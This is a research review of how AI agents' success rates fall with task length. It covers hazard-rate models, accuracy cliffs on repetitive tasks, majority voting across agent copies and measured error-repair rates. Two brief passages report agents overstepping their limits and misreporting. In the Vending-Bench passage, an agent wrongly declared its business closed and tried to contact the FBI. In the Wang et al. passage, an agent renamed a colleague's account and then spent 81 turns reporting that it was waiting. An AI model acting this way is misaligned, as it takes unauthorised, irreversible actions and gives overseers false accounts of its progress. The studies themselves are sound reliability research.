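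A bigger problem is that the projections to longer tasks don't follow from the geometric law. Mittal reports a mean reliability of 0.61 per step and uses it with that law to project 42% success at eight steps and 24% at 100. But 0.61⁸ is about 2%, and 0.61¹⁰⁰ is effectively zero. No other per-step reliability would produce both projections, because 42% at eight steps requires 0.897 and 24% at 100 steps requires 0.986.

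Averaging could account for the figures. If someone calculates rᴴ for each combination of model and task and then takes the mean, the combinations that almost never fail keep the average up, just as easy tasks do in a mixture. If a quarter of the combinations had perfect or near-perfect reliability, the average would stay around 25% at 100 steps. Mittal's description does not mention such a calculation. If the projections came from one, they don't describe any particular agent's chance of success or follow from a single reliability of 0.61.

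### Does the error rate rise within Mittal's runs?

On long tasks, mean accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last third. Mittal concludes that the hazard rises as a run goes on. He also reports that once a model makes an error, it rarely recovers.

If that is true, average accuracy would fall even with a constant hazard, because more and more runs would already have gone wrong. Suppose each run has 30 steps and three in eight runs are wrong from the start, perhaps because the model is too weak for the task. The other runs have a constant 1.4% risk of going wrong at each step and never recover. Average accuracy is then 58% in the first third of the steps and 44% in the last third, which matches Mittal's figures.

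A better measure would be the error rate among runs that have been correct so far, or a measure like Sinha and colleagues' turn accuracy, which ignores mistakes inherited from earlier turns. Mittal does not say whether a step counts as wrong just because it builds on an earlier wrong result. Sinha and colleagues therefore have stronger evidence that models become less accurate during a run.

Part of the decline in Mittal's experiments may come from output that the software could not read as a valid action. The model produced such output at least once in 21% of runs, and did so more often on longer tasks. Better training in tool use might prevent these failures without changing how the model reasons.

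### Steps or context?

Mittal also tested whether models fail because they take many steps or because their context gets long. He presented the same series of operations in three ways. The natural version gave one operation per turn and kept the whole history. The compressed version had as many turns but kept only the recent history and a summary of the current state. The third version gave all the operations at once.

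Doubling the number of operations cut the odds of success by 36% in the natural version and by 50% in the compressed one, so shortening the context made the decline steeper. When the model received all the operations at once, its success rates were lower throughout, but each doubling cut the odds by 33%, which is not significantly different from the natural version. Mittal concludes that the decline is caused by the number of steps, not the length of the context.

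The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that cutting a model's history can hurt its performance. Compression may remove information or earlier reasoning that the model needs, and that loss could outweigh any benefit from a shorter context. No series had more than 32 operations, so the contexts were probably short anyway. A cleaner test would keep the operations the same and add irrelevant text between them.

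Sinha and colleagues found the opposite effect when they let Gemma3 12B see only its most recent turns. The model stayed accurate for longer, and it did better the less history it could see. Their task suits this approach because each new total depends only on the last total and the new word. Mittal's tasks include several accounts and a variable that a model may have to find far back in the history. Whether deleting history helps probably depends on how much of it the agent still needs, so a rule such as "keep the context short" will not transfer from one kind of task to another.

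The natural version's results also count against a single geometric law. Under a constant hazard, doubling the length at least halves the odds of success, but here it cut them by only 36%. One would expect a smaller cut like this from pooling models and tasks with very different reliabilities, as Mittal did for this comparison.

### Runs that derail

In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) survey 1,547 papers on long tasks. They consider it useful to start by assuming that errors are independent, but think the evidence points towards "bimodal outcomes (fine, or catastrophically derailed)". If they are right, an average success rate would combine two very different kinds of run.

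Their main evidence comes from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which had language models run a simulated vending-machine business. An agent starts with $500, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. Each job is simple, but a run lasts up to 2,000 messages. The score is the agent's net worth at the end. This is more informative here than a pass or fail, because a pass-or-fail test always has two outcomes, however the agent behaves.

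Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average, $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But only three of the runs made money. The lowest score was $476, so the two unsuccessful runs ended between $476 and $500, and the other three must have averaged about $3,370. The scores seem to fall into two groups, but five runs are very few, and when a business reinvests its profits, small early differences can grow into large final ones without anything going badly wrong.

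Backlund and Petersson describe a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed an order had arrived before it had, and could not stock the machine. It then wrongly concluded the business had failed, wrote to executives who did not exist and declared the business closed. When the $2 daily charges continued, it tried to contact the FBI. Each false belief led to the next, much as self-conditioning would predict, though nobody reran the episode with the first mistake corrected. Across all the models, Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the breakdowns and when the context filled up.

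*Beyond pass@1* (2026) calls such episodes meltdowns and proposes detecting them automatically by measuring how unpredictable an agent's recent sequence of tool calls has become. This detector could show when a breakdown began, but it would not explain the cause, which the paper leaves to later work.

Chen and colleagues also cite *Strained Coherence* (2026), which looked for a warning sign in runs on command-line tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and flagged those in which the agent noted a conflict in its own reasoning and carried on anyway. Among 44 runs by a Qwen model, flagged runs failed 47 percentage points more often than the rest. Among 43 runs by a Gemma 4 model, the difference was not statistically significant.

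The sign typically appeared 83–84% of the way through a run, which is late for a warning. It also doesn't show that the agent's earlier errors caused its failure, because an agent facing a task beyond its abilities is more likely both to run into contradictions and to fail. The same objection applies to Chen and colleagues' third piece of evidence, an analysis of 16,758 programming runs. Capable models often found the right code and then failed to fix it. That shows where the failures occur, but fixing code may be harder than finding it.

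None of these studies measured how the error rate per step changes during a run when the leading agents of 2026 do realistic work. The newest models tested by Sinha and colleagues and by Mittal date from 2025. Thinking removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models, so newer agents may show much less of it. A researcher could test this by pausing an agent halfway through a programming task, making two copies of its files and history, planting a mistake in one, and comparing how many new mistakes the agent makes when it continues from each.

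Testing whether runs derail would require many attempts at one task, scored with partial credit. If an agent has an independent 1% chance of a mistake at each of 100 steps, more than 99% of its runs will contain four mistakes or fewer, and the scores will bunch near the top. If it instead has a 1% chance per step of derailing permanently, 37% of runs will be perfect, 24% will derail in the second half and 39% in the first. Those scores would form one tall peak at the top and a long spread below it. A second peak would require something more, such as a risk of derailing that is concentrated near the start.

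## Accuracy cliffs and the accumulation of small internal errors

Repetitive tasks with one right answer largely avoid the unequal difficulty that complicates METR's curves. Adding two long numbers, for example, requires the same operation at every digit, and a program can check the answer at any length. Difficulty still varies, for instance with how many digits carry, but much less than between two programming tasks.

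Researchers have used several tasks of this kind, asking a language model to write out the whole answer in one reply without a calculator or code. Each letter, digit, list element or move in the answer counts as one step.

### Pattern matching and collapsing reasoning

Some earlier researchers took failures on long problems as evidence that models cannot reason through many steps. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and its accuracy fell to near zero on larger problems. After further training on 1.8 million multiplication examples, GPT-3 was almost perfect at the sizes it was trained on but failed at larger ones. The paper concluded that models match parts of a problem to examples from training without learning to combine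 the steps.

They also argued mathematically that success must decline exponentially. Suppose a model goes wrong with probability ε at each step, and returns from a wrong value to the right one with probability at most c. If sₙ is the chance of being right after n steps, then

sₙ ≤ (1 − ε − c) × sₙ₋₁ + c,

and success falls towards a ceiling of c/(c + ε). The ceiling is near zero only if c is much smaller than ε, which they considered reasonable because they had in mind models that recover by luck. In Miranda's example of an agent that can get back on track, the ceiling is 91%. So the argument applies only to models that rarely repair their errors.

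*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models that reason before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Beyond a certain number of disks, accuracy collapsed to zero. Near that point the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving the models the algorithm for solving the puzzle did not help.

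Part of the collapse in accuracy comes from measuring puzzle size in disks instead of moves. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that got 99.5% of moves right would solve 86% of five-disk puzzles, 53% of seven-disk puzzles and 8% of nine-disk puzzles. Multiplication has a milder version of the same problem, because the number of partial products grows with the square of the number of digits (*The Architecture of Errors*, 2026).

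A constant error rate per move still cannot explain the results. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) attributed the failures to limits on output length and to some puzzles being unsolvable. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the largest puzzles and replied that models usually went wrong long before reaching the output limit, at around move 40 of the 255 in the eight-disk puzzle. That suggests an error rate of roughly 2.5% per move. At that rate, a model would solve fewer than half of five-disk puzzles, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them, so the error rate per move was apparently higher in the larger puzzles.

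### Steeper than exponential

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured this more carefully in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, with all tools switched off. In their letter-replacement task, a model replaces every letter in a string with the next one in a short alphabet. In the addition task, it adds two numbers with the same number of digits. In Pauli multiplication, which comes from quantum mechanics, it combines two strings of the symbols I, X, Y and Z position by position while keeping track of an overall factor with four possible values. An answer counts as correct only if all of it is right.

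The table shows the length at which each model's success rate fell to 50%, which Hou and colleagues call the accuracy cliff. They did not test every model on every task.

| Model | Letter replacement (13-letter alphabet) | Addition | Pauli multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 167 letters | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 55 letters | 73 digits | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 letters | 344 digits | 89 symbols |
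| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16 letters | 244 digits | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 letters | 79 digits | 32 symbols |

The same model can hit the cliff at different lengths on different tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet could add numbers of more than 200 digits but lost track of a much simpler letter rule after about 16 letters.

Hou and colleagues obtained 19 success curves using different alphabets and scoring rules, with cliffs at lengths from 7 to 344. Their own formula fitted all 19 clearly better than an exponential curve, which would follow from independent errors at a constant rate. Success stayed high for longer than on an exponential curve and then fell faster. The word "cliff" slightly exaggerates how steep the fall was. With each curve rescaled to put its 50% point at 100 steps, success took between 61 and 155 steps to fall from 80% to 20%, compared with 200 for an exponential.

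Their formula for success at length N is

exp(−β₀ × N × α^(N−1)),

where β₀ is the error rate on a task of one step and α is the factor by which each added step multiplies that rate. An α of 1 gives the exponential. The fitted values ran from 1.003 to 1.10, and even the smallest matters when N is in the hundreds.

Hou and colleagues could not show that this formula was better than three other two-parameter formulas. A stretched exponential, which is the same as the Weibull model, fitted best on 14 curves, their own formula on three and a logistic curve on two. A formula with a quadratic exponent was never best but often came close. All four put the cliff in nearly the same place, so the finding that the hazard rises with length is well supported whichever formula is used. The steepness of the curves corresponds to a Weibull κ of roughly 1.3 to 3, whereas METR's agents have values below 1.

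Unequal difficulty could explain this contrast by flattening METR's curves, an effect that disappears when every step is alike. The contrast doesn't prove this explanation, because METR's agents can also use tools and check their work.

### Total length or position?

In Hou and colleagues' formula, the error rate at each step depends on the total length of the task, not on how many steps the model has completed. With β₀ = 0.0028 and α = 1.005, the rate is 0.46% at every step of a 100-step task and 0.75% at every step of a 200-step task.

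Hou and colleagues interpret the curves as evidence that earlier steps affect later ones, much like self-conditioning. But an error rate that rose with position could produce the same success curve. Recording where the first error occurs would distinguish the two explanations, but they analyse only whether complete answers are right. In the example, 63% of 100-step answers are correct. The first 100 steps of a 200-step answer would also be flawless 63% of the time if only position mattered, but 47% of the time if total length mattered, as in the formula.

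Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves of the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks but failed before move 50 with 12. The shortest solution with 12 disks begins with the entire ten-disk solution, so the model failed on moves it could make in the smaller puzzle. This suggests that failure depends on the total length of the task, although the model may have approached the larger puzzle differently.

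Hou and colleagues put ten problems in each prompt, so total length is ambiguous in their own experiments too. GPT-5's cliff at 167 letters per problem occurred in a reply containing about 1,670 letters of answers. With one problem per prompt, the cliffs might occur at longer lengths.

They split each Pauli problem into two or three parts, prompted the model separately for each, and had it combine the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro's cliff moved from about 80 symbols to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. Splitting would have had no effect if errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate, because the chance of getting both halves right would equal the chance of getting the whole problem right. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained much less when the overall factor counted, because it often made mistakes while combining correct parts. With two parts, it combined them correctly 82% of the time.

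Hou and colleagues also built a physics-style model in which every position's correctness randomly influences every other's. The model produces a cliff only because they assume these influences stay equally strong as the task grows. With the scaling physicists normally use, the cliff disappears. Hou and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open what causes the cliff.

### How small errors could cross a threshold

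*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, ICML 2026) proposes a mechanism that starts with attention, the part of a language model that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the choice of the next.

1. At each step of a long sum, the model should attend only to two digits and a carry. It also gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens.
2. Each irrelevant token slightly shifts the internal vector from which the model chooses its next token. A longer task has more such tokens, so the total shift is larger.
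3. The model chooses the token closest to the vector. A small shift therefore has no effect, because the right token is still the closest.
4. Once the shift exceeds a threshold, the model chooses a wrong token, and the answer is wrong.

The third step explains why accuracy stays near 100% on short tasks. Choosing a token works like rounding, which removes small errors before they can do harm.

To get a formula, Raju and Netrapalli consider the largest shift that occurs while the model writes an answer. They assume that this shift has q independent components, each following a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of σc, where c is the length of the task. The answer is correct if the squared length of the shift is below τ², where τ is the threshold. They define the noise rate r as qσ²/τ², and the accuracy is then

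γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where Γ is the gamma function and γ is its lower incomplete version. They interpret q as the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong.

The formula is much simpler when q is 2. The squared length of a shift with two such components follows an exponential distribution with mean 2σ²c², so it stays below τ² with probability 1 − exp(−τ²/(2σ²c²)). Since r is 2σ²/τ² in this case,

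accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

With an r of 0.0001, accuracy is almost exactly 100% at 10 steps, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200.

### Eight tasks and one failure

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with reasoning enabled. The eight tasks were reversing a list, applying a chain of simple calculations, Dziri and colleagues' optimisation problem, the Tower of Hanoi, decimal addition with and without a prescribed method, binary addition, and multiplying 7,869 by increasingly long numbers. The formula fit nearly all the results well. According to the fitted parameters, accuracy fell to 50% at lengths ranging from about eight digits, for Flash on multiplication, to about 200 steps, for Pro on the chain of calculations.

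For the Tower of Hanoi, they kept the number of disks at ten, varied how many moves the model had to write, and supplied a rule that determines each move directly. Accuracy still collapsed. They argue that accumulated noise explains this better than a failure of reasoning, because the rule left nothing to work out. Shojaee and colleagues saw much the same result and concluded that models are bad at following logical steps. Both groups agree that the models fail to carry out a known procedure. A smooth curve fits the failures, which gives some support to the noise explanation, but Hou and colleagues' experience with four rival formulas shows how easily such a curve can fit.

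The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model uses different methods for numbers of different lengths, so no single noise rate applies. The formula fitted when they made the model split the numbers into digits and follow a fixed procedure. This is consistent with their suspicion, but they did not examine which methods the model used. Hou and colleagues also tested the model on addition. They found a cliff at 344 digits and reported no such irregularity, though their prompts contained ten sums instead of one.

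The fitted values of q also raise doubts about its meaning. In binary addition, each digit of the answer has only one wrong alternative, yet q was between 5 and 10. In ordinary decimal addition, where each digit has nine wrong alternatives, q was about 1.5 for Flash and 2.3 for DeepSeek. The models' reasoning may contain other tokens that could go wrong, but q does not look like a simple count of wrong options.

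The results also do not establish how the errors add up. Raju and Netrapalli assume that the errors push in the same direction, so the typical shift grows in proportion to length. If the errors were unrelated, it would grow with the square root of length. Both versions fitted equally well on average, and Raju and Netrapalli chose the first because it gave smaller values of q.

Changing the prompt provides more direct evidence for the mechanism. Raju and Netrapalli asked Flash to label each digit with its place value and multiply the numbers as polynomials, to make the relevant digits easier to find. Flash's noise rate fell from 0.022 to 0.0038, and it became more accurate than Pro was with the ordinary prompt. However, the new prompt also changed the order of the calculation, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

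### A cliff or a long tail?

The two formulas can agree closely around the 50% point and still make very different predictions for long tasks. In the table, the threshold formula uses q = 2 and r = 0.0001. Hou and colleagues' formula uses parameters that match the threshold formula at 100 and 200 steps, and the constant error rate matches the threshold formula at 100 steps.

| Length in steps | Threshold formula | Hou and colleagues' formula | Constant error rate |
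|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 97% | 96% |
| 50 | 98% | 84% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 0.03% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 1% | effectively 0% | 1% |
| 2,000 | 0.2% | effectively 0% | 0.01% |

Hou and colleagues' formula has a real cliff. The threshold formula's tail eventually lies above even the exponential, because in a few long problems the errors nearly cancel by chance.

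For long tasks, the threshold formula's accuracy is proportional to c^(−αq). Here α is Raju and Netrapalli's exponent for how the shift grows with length, which they set to 1. Their main text mistakenly gives c^(−2αq), but the expansion in their appendix leads to the exponent used here. With a q of 2, doubling the length of a long task therefore cuts accuracy to a quarter of its previous value, while the main text's formula would cut it to a sixteenth. METR's log-logistic curve has the same kind of tail, with β in place of q.

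Neither group fitted the other's formula, and in all four of Hou and colleagues' candidate formulas, accuracy falls at least exponentially at long lengths. In the example, 50 problems of 400 steps would be enough to distinguish the two formulas, because the threshold formula gives a 96% chance of at least one correct answer, while Hou and colleagues' formula gives about 1%.

### Losing one's place

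Accuracy may depend on something other than length, such as how repetitive the input is. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to make exact copies of strings with many repeated patterns. On the longer strings, accuracy often fell well below 50%. When they kept the length at 1,000 and varied the amount of repetition, accuracy fell as repetition increased.

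They think a model finds its place by looking for an earlier passage that resembles what it has just written, and goes wrong when several passages look alike. This would be one large mistake rather than an accumulation of small ones. Strings made from fewer symbols contain more passages that look alike, so this might also explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro's cliff in letter replacement came at 12 letters with a four-letter alphabet but 21 with a 13-letter one, and why all three models Raju and Netrapalli tested did worse on binary than on decimal addition.

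### What carries over to agents

The cliff lengths do not indicate how long an agent can work. An agent with a code tool can add two numbers in a file by writing a short program, which is the same whether the numbers have ten digits or ten thousand. If the numbers are in its instructions instead, the agent has to copy them into the program, and copying is one of the tasks on which newer models fail.

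An agent that checks a calculation by repeating it in the same way may make the same mistake again. In Raju and Netrapalli's model, the internal error depends on the problem and the prompt, not on chance. Shojaee and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy still collapsed when they removed the randomness from its choice of tokens. Using a program or a different method could expose the mistake.

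When an agent works in its own text, its success on short tasks is a poor predictor of its success on long ones. A model that gets 98% of 50-step answers right would get about 93% of 200-step answers right if its error rate were constant, but only 22% under the threshold formula in the table.

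## Detecting and repairing errors

An agent with tools can check its work. In the invoice job, it could compare each ledger entry with the invoice before moving on. A wrong amount would then cause the task to fail only if the agent missed it or could not correct it.

Suppose the agent makes an error at a fraction e of steps and repairs a share ρ of its errors before they do any damage. Fatal errors then occur at a rate of e(1 − ρ) per step, and the chance of completing n steps is

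[1 − e(1 − ρ)]ⁿ.

With a 2% error rate per step and no repair, the half-life is 34 steps. If the agent repairs 90% of its errors, the half-life is about 346 steps. The success rate still declines exponentially, but about ten times more slowly.

Halving the share of errors that go unrepaired has the same effect as halving the error rate. Raising ρ, the share repaired, from 90% to 95% therefore doubles the half-life, just as raising it from zero to 50% does. But an agent has to notice an error before it can fix it, so an agent that notices 90% of its errors and fixes 90% of those repairs only 81%, and its half-life is 182 steps.

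Checking can also introduce errors. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) tested two correction methods with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on hard questions. The better one corrected 47% of wrong answers but made 4.5% of right answers wrong. At those rates, an agent that reviewed 1,000 ledger entries, 20 of them wrong, would correct about nine and introduce 44 new errors. The review would reduce the number of errors only if more than about 9% of the entries were wrong to begin with. A model would probably make fewer such mistakes on easy entries than on hard questions, but reviewing them would not necessarily help. Chen and colleagues conclude from the literature that self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning unless the model has something external to check against.

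### A run with three states

Repairs take time, and an agent may do something irreversible before it finishes one. A model can allow for this with three states: on track, in error and failed. At each step, an agent that is on track has a 2% chance of making an error. An agent in error has an 18% chance of repairing it, a 2% chance of failing for good and an 80% chance of remaining in error. It therefore repairs nine errors in ten, and an error lasts five steps on average.

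The hazard depends on what happens to a run that ends with an error still unrepaired.

| Task length in steps | Hazard if the scorer passes an unrepaired error | Hazard if the scorer fails it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2.00% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 1.63% |
| 5 | 0.11% | 0.90% |
| 10 | 0.16% | 0.40% |
| 20 | 0.18% | 0.20% |
| 50 | 0.18% | 0.18% |

The agent and its error rate are the same in both columns. The hazard rises under lenient scoring, because a run has to go wrong before it can fail for good. Strict scoring makes it fall instead, because very short tasks end before the agent has time to fix anything. In both cases, the hazard settles at 0.18%, which gives a half-life of about 378 steps.

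A hazard that keeps changing over hundreds of steps must have another cause. If an agent wrote good tests early, it might repair a growing share of its errors, and the hazard would fall. If the share it repaired dropped from 90% to 50% as unfinished work piled up, the hazard would rise about fivefold with no change in the error rate. If no error were fatal, the success rate under the strict scorer would level off at 90%, much as in Miranda's model.

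*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits chains of states like this one to records of agents' runs, with success and failure as the final states. The method is meaningful only where the data support its assumption that the next state depends only on the current one. An agent that has more trouble fixing old errors than new ones would violate that assumption.

### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

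An engineer can also run several copies of an agent and compare their answers, which doesn't require any copy to detect a mistake. John von Neumann worked out the principle in the 1950s for computers whose components sometimes gave the wrong output. In his design, several copies of a component perform each operation, and the majority result passes to the next stage. If three copies each err independently 1% of the time, two or more are wrong in only 0.03% of cases.

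Copies of an agent are much more reliable if they vote after every step than if they vote only at the end. An agent with a 1% error rate per step gets through 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time. If three such agents each did the whole job, two or more of them would be right only 30% of the time. If they voted after every step, the job would come out right 97% of the time, because each vote removes errors before the next step builds on them.

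Von Neumann had to allow for faults in the components that counted the votes, and those faults limited how reliable his machine could be. Ordinary software can count agents' votes, and it almost never miscounts.

### A million moves without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied step-by-step voting to the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small model they class as non-reasoning, although the replies they reproduce show it working through the position before giving a move.

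Each call to the model covered a single move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy that determines every move, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, which went into the next prompt. For each move, the software collected replies until one answer had appeared three more times than any other. It discarded replies that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because these often came from confused reasoning.

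Every move was correct. The run needed at least three replies per move, or more than 3.1 million in total. The shortest reply in the first round of voting had 256 tokens, so the output probably totaled at least 800 million tokens. Meyerson and colleagues chose gpt-4.1-mini because it had the lowest projected cost of the proprietary models they tested. The reasoning model o3-mini made fewer errors per move but would have cost more overall.

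To calculate how reliable the voting is, suppose that only one wrong answer competes with the right one, and that each vote is independent and right with probability p. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. Swapping all the right and wrong votes gives a sequence of the same length in which the wrong answer wins. The original contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is [p/(1 − p)]ᵏ times as likely as the swapped version. Since this holds for every such pair, the right answer wins with probability

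pᵏ / [pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ].

At 99% accuracy per vote and a lead of three votes, the odds in favour of the right answer are 99³, or about 970,000 to 1. Over more than a million steps, the chance of getting every step right is then 34%. A lead of four raises the odds to 96 million to 1 and the chance to 99%.

| Accuracy per vote | Success over 1,048,575 steps, lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 | Lead of 8 |
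|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | effectively 0% | effectively 0% | effectively 0% | 98% |
| 99% | effectively 0% | 34% | 99% | over 99.99% |
| 99.9% | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

At 99% accuracy, raising the lead from three to four adds about one vote per step. The success rate still falls exponentially with the number of steps, but the half-life rises from 69 steps without voting to about 670,000 with a lead of three and 67 million with a lead of four. The lead needed for a given success rate therefore grows only with the logarithm of the task's length.

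One perfect run is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. The individual moves are better evidence that the voting worked as intended, because the number of undecided moves fell exponentially with each round after the third, as the theory predicts.

When models made one move per call, the error rate per move hardly changed as Meyerson and colleagues added disks. It seemed to rise with puzzle size when Shojaee and colleagues had models write out the whole solution. The two experiments used different models and prompts, but together they suggest that the accuracy cliffs come from doing many moves in one reply rather than from the moves themselves.

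### Where voting fails

The formula assumes that errors are independent. Most moves needed only a few votes, but move 10,241 took 18. In the wrong replies that Meyerson and colleagues reproduce, the model read a list of disks from the wrong end and concluded that disk 14 was on top of a peg, when the top disk was actually disk 2. They found no apparent reason why this position was so much harder than others.

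If the model's accuracy on some step is below 50%, extra votes make the result worse. At 40% accuracy, the right answer wins 23% of the time when a three-vote lead is required and 16% when a four-vote lead is required. With a three-vote lead, one such step among the million would limit the success rate for the whole task to 23%.

*Odds Law* (2026) derives a general version of this limit. As the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that something the voters share, such as their training, has pushed their accuracy below 50%. With a correlation of only 0.1 between votes, the vote share of a thousand voters varies about as much as that of ten independent ones. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that when agents' errors are more correlated on bad proposals than on good ones, unanimous approval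 can be weaker evidence of quality. This is an obvious concern when copies of one model review one another's work. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that rewording the prompt for each vote might make the copies' errors less alike.

Voting also works only when correct answers match, and two correct programs are rarely identical. In *DIANOIA* (2026), voting among five attempts raised scores on a set of short programming problems by only two percentage points. Running each program against tests avoids this problem, but someone has to write the tests. For a step such as choosing a research question, there may be no test and no single right answer.

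The Hanoi prompts also contained the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. In most long tasks, the agent has to find the steps itself. Meyerson and colleagues tested a more general system on multiplication. Some agents proposed ways of splitting a problem in two, and others voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved all the five-digit problems and about 95% of the six-digit ones. This is promising, but multiplication splits easily into smaller problems with exact answers. Voting on individual steps can help agents carry out a plan accurately, but it won't correct a bad plan they have agreed on.

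Some actions cannot be undone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Returning the agent to an earlier point would not have restored the account's name.

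One study of 95 failed runs by teams of agents judged that restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough to recover from 35 of them. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. Voting may prevent a mistaken irreversible action only if it takes place before the action.

### How often agents repair their own errors

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs containing 1,403 errors. Two language models marked the errors independently, and three researchers checked every one. An error counted as repaired if the record showed that the agent had removed it, or found a valid way round it, without outside help. Agents repaired 55% of errors on desktop tasks, such as editing spreadsheets, and 33% on web tasks. Half of the repairs took at most two steps on desktop tasks and three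 on web tasks, though one took 78.

*LH-Bench* (2026) reports a higher repair rate for agents turning website designs into code. A language model extracted 590 errors from 96 runs, and the agents had repaired 70% of them. The last column of the table shows how many times longer each repair rate would make the half-life if every unrepaired error were fatal.

| Work | Model | Errors repaired | Half-life multiplied by |
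|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46% | 1.8 |
| Desktop tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66% | 2.9 |
| Desktop tasks | Kimi K2.5 | 61% | 2.6 |
| Web tasks | GPT-5 | 33% | 1.5 |
| Design to code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 71% | 3.5 |
| Design to code | GPT-5.2 | 74% | 3.8 |
| Design to code | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64% | 2.7 |

None of the rates is close to the 90% that would multiply the half-life by ten, and they depend heavily on the kind of error. In the design-to-code runs, 71% of the errors were failed tool calls, such as timeouts and missing files, which are relatively easy to notice. The agents repaired more than 85% of the errors that produced structured, compiler-style feedback, but only 17% of those that gave ambiguous signals about configuration. Engineers might therefore gain more from clearer error messages than from a better model.

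The web and desktop rates are hard to compare because the agents used different models and scaffolds, and the web records had no screenshots. The comparison between the two Claude models is fairer. On tasks where all three desktop agents made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64% of its errors and Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 44%, though the errors differed.

These rates are also not the ρ in the formula, because an unrepaired error is not always fatal. In the runs with errors, agents completed 60% of tasks when they repaired every error, 18% when they repaired some and 21% when they repaired none. The 40% that failed even though the agent repaired every error may have failed because of errors that nobody marked, or because the agent was unable to finish.

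Duan and colleagues also looked for signs that agents learn from repairs during a run. After repairing one error, agents repaired 76% of later errors of the same type and 48% of later errors of other types. Some types of error are easier to fix than others, so an agent that repaired one error would probably have repaired another of the same type without the practice. If the difference did come from learning, the hazard would fall during a run.

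### Why agents miss errors

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,794 runs of command-line tasks by seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. In 71% of the 610 successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error. This confirms that agents often make mistakes even in runs that pass, but it is not a repair rate because it leaves out the failed runs.

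In the failed runs, the decisive error typically came at about step 7 and its first visible sign at about step 16. In one run, GPT-5 tried to move into a repository's folder, and the command failed without printing anything. GPT-5 then built a whole website in the wrong folder before an error message appeared, 21 steps after the mistake.

Successful and failed runs were about equally likely to contain warning signs, but agents responded to them in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. Part of this gap may come from how Zhao and colleagues measured responses. They counted only those made while the run could still be saved, and in many failed runs the first sign appeared after that point.

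Wang and colleagues found that agents also miss errors when the run's record contains evidence of them. In 72% of the failed runs they studied, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model made these judgements. The sample contained no successful runs, so it cannot show how often agents act on such evidence in general.

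*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Models were more likely to flag a wrong claim when it appeared to come from someone else than when the same words appeared in their own reasoning. A scaffold could use this by presenting an agent's conclusions to it as messages from another party. The benefit may be smaller than it looks, because models often reached the right answer without explicitly rejecting the wrong claim.

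### Why human success declines more slowly

The human curve in METR's data has a κ of about 0.37, well below the agents' values. Ord suggested that humans may be better at repairing their errors, and that the data may combine people of different abilities. The way METR collected the attempts could also have affected κ.

Better repair can explain the shape of people's success curve only if they repair a larger share of errors on longer tasks. Repairing a constant share would only lengthen their half-life. This is possible, since someone who works on a problem for 12 hours has more opportunities to discover an early mistake than someone who works for one hour. But the METR data contain only the results of people's attempts, not the errors they made and repaired.

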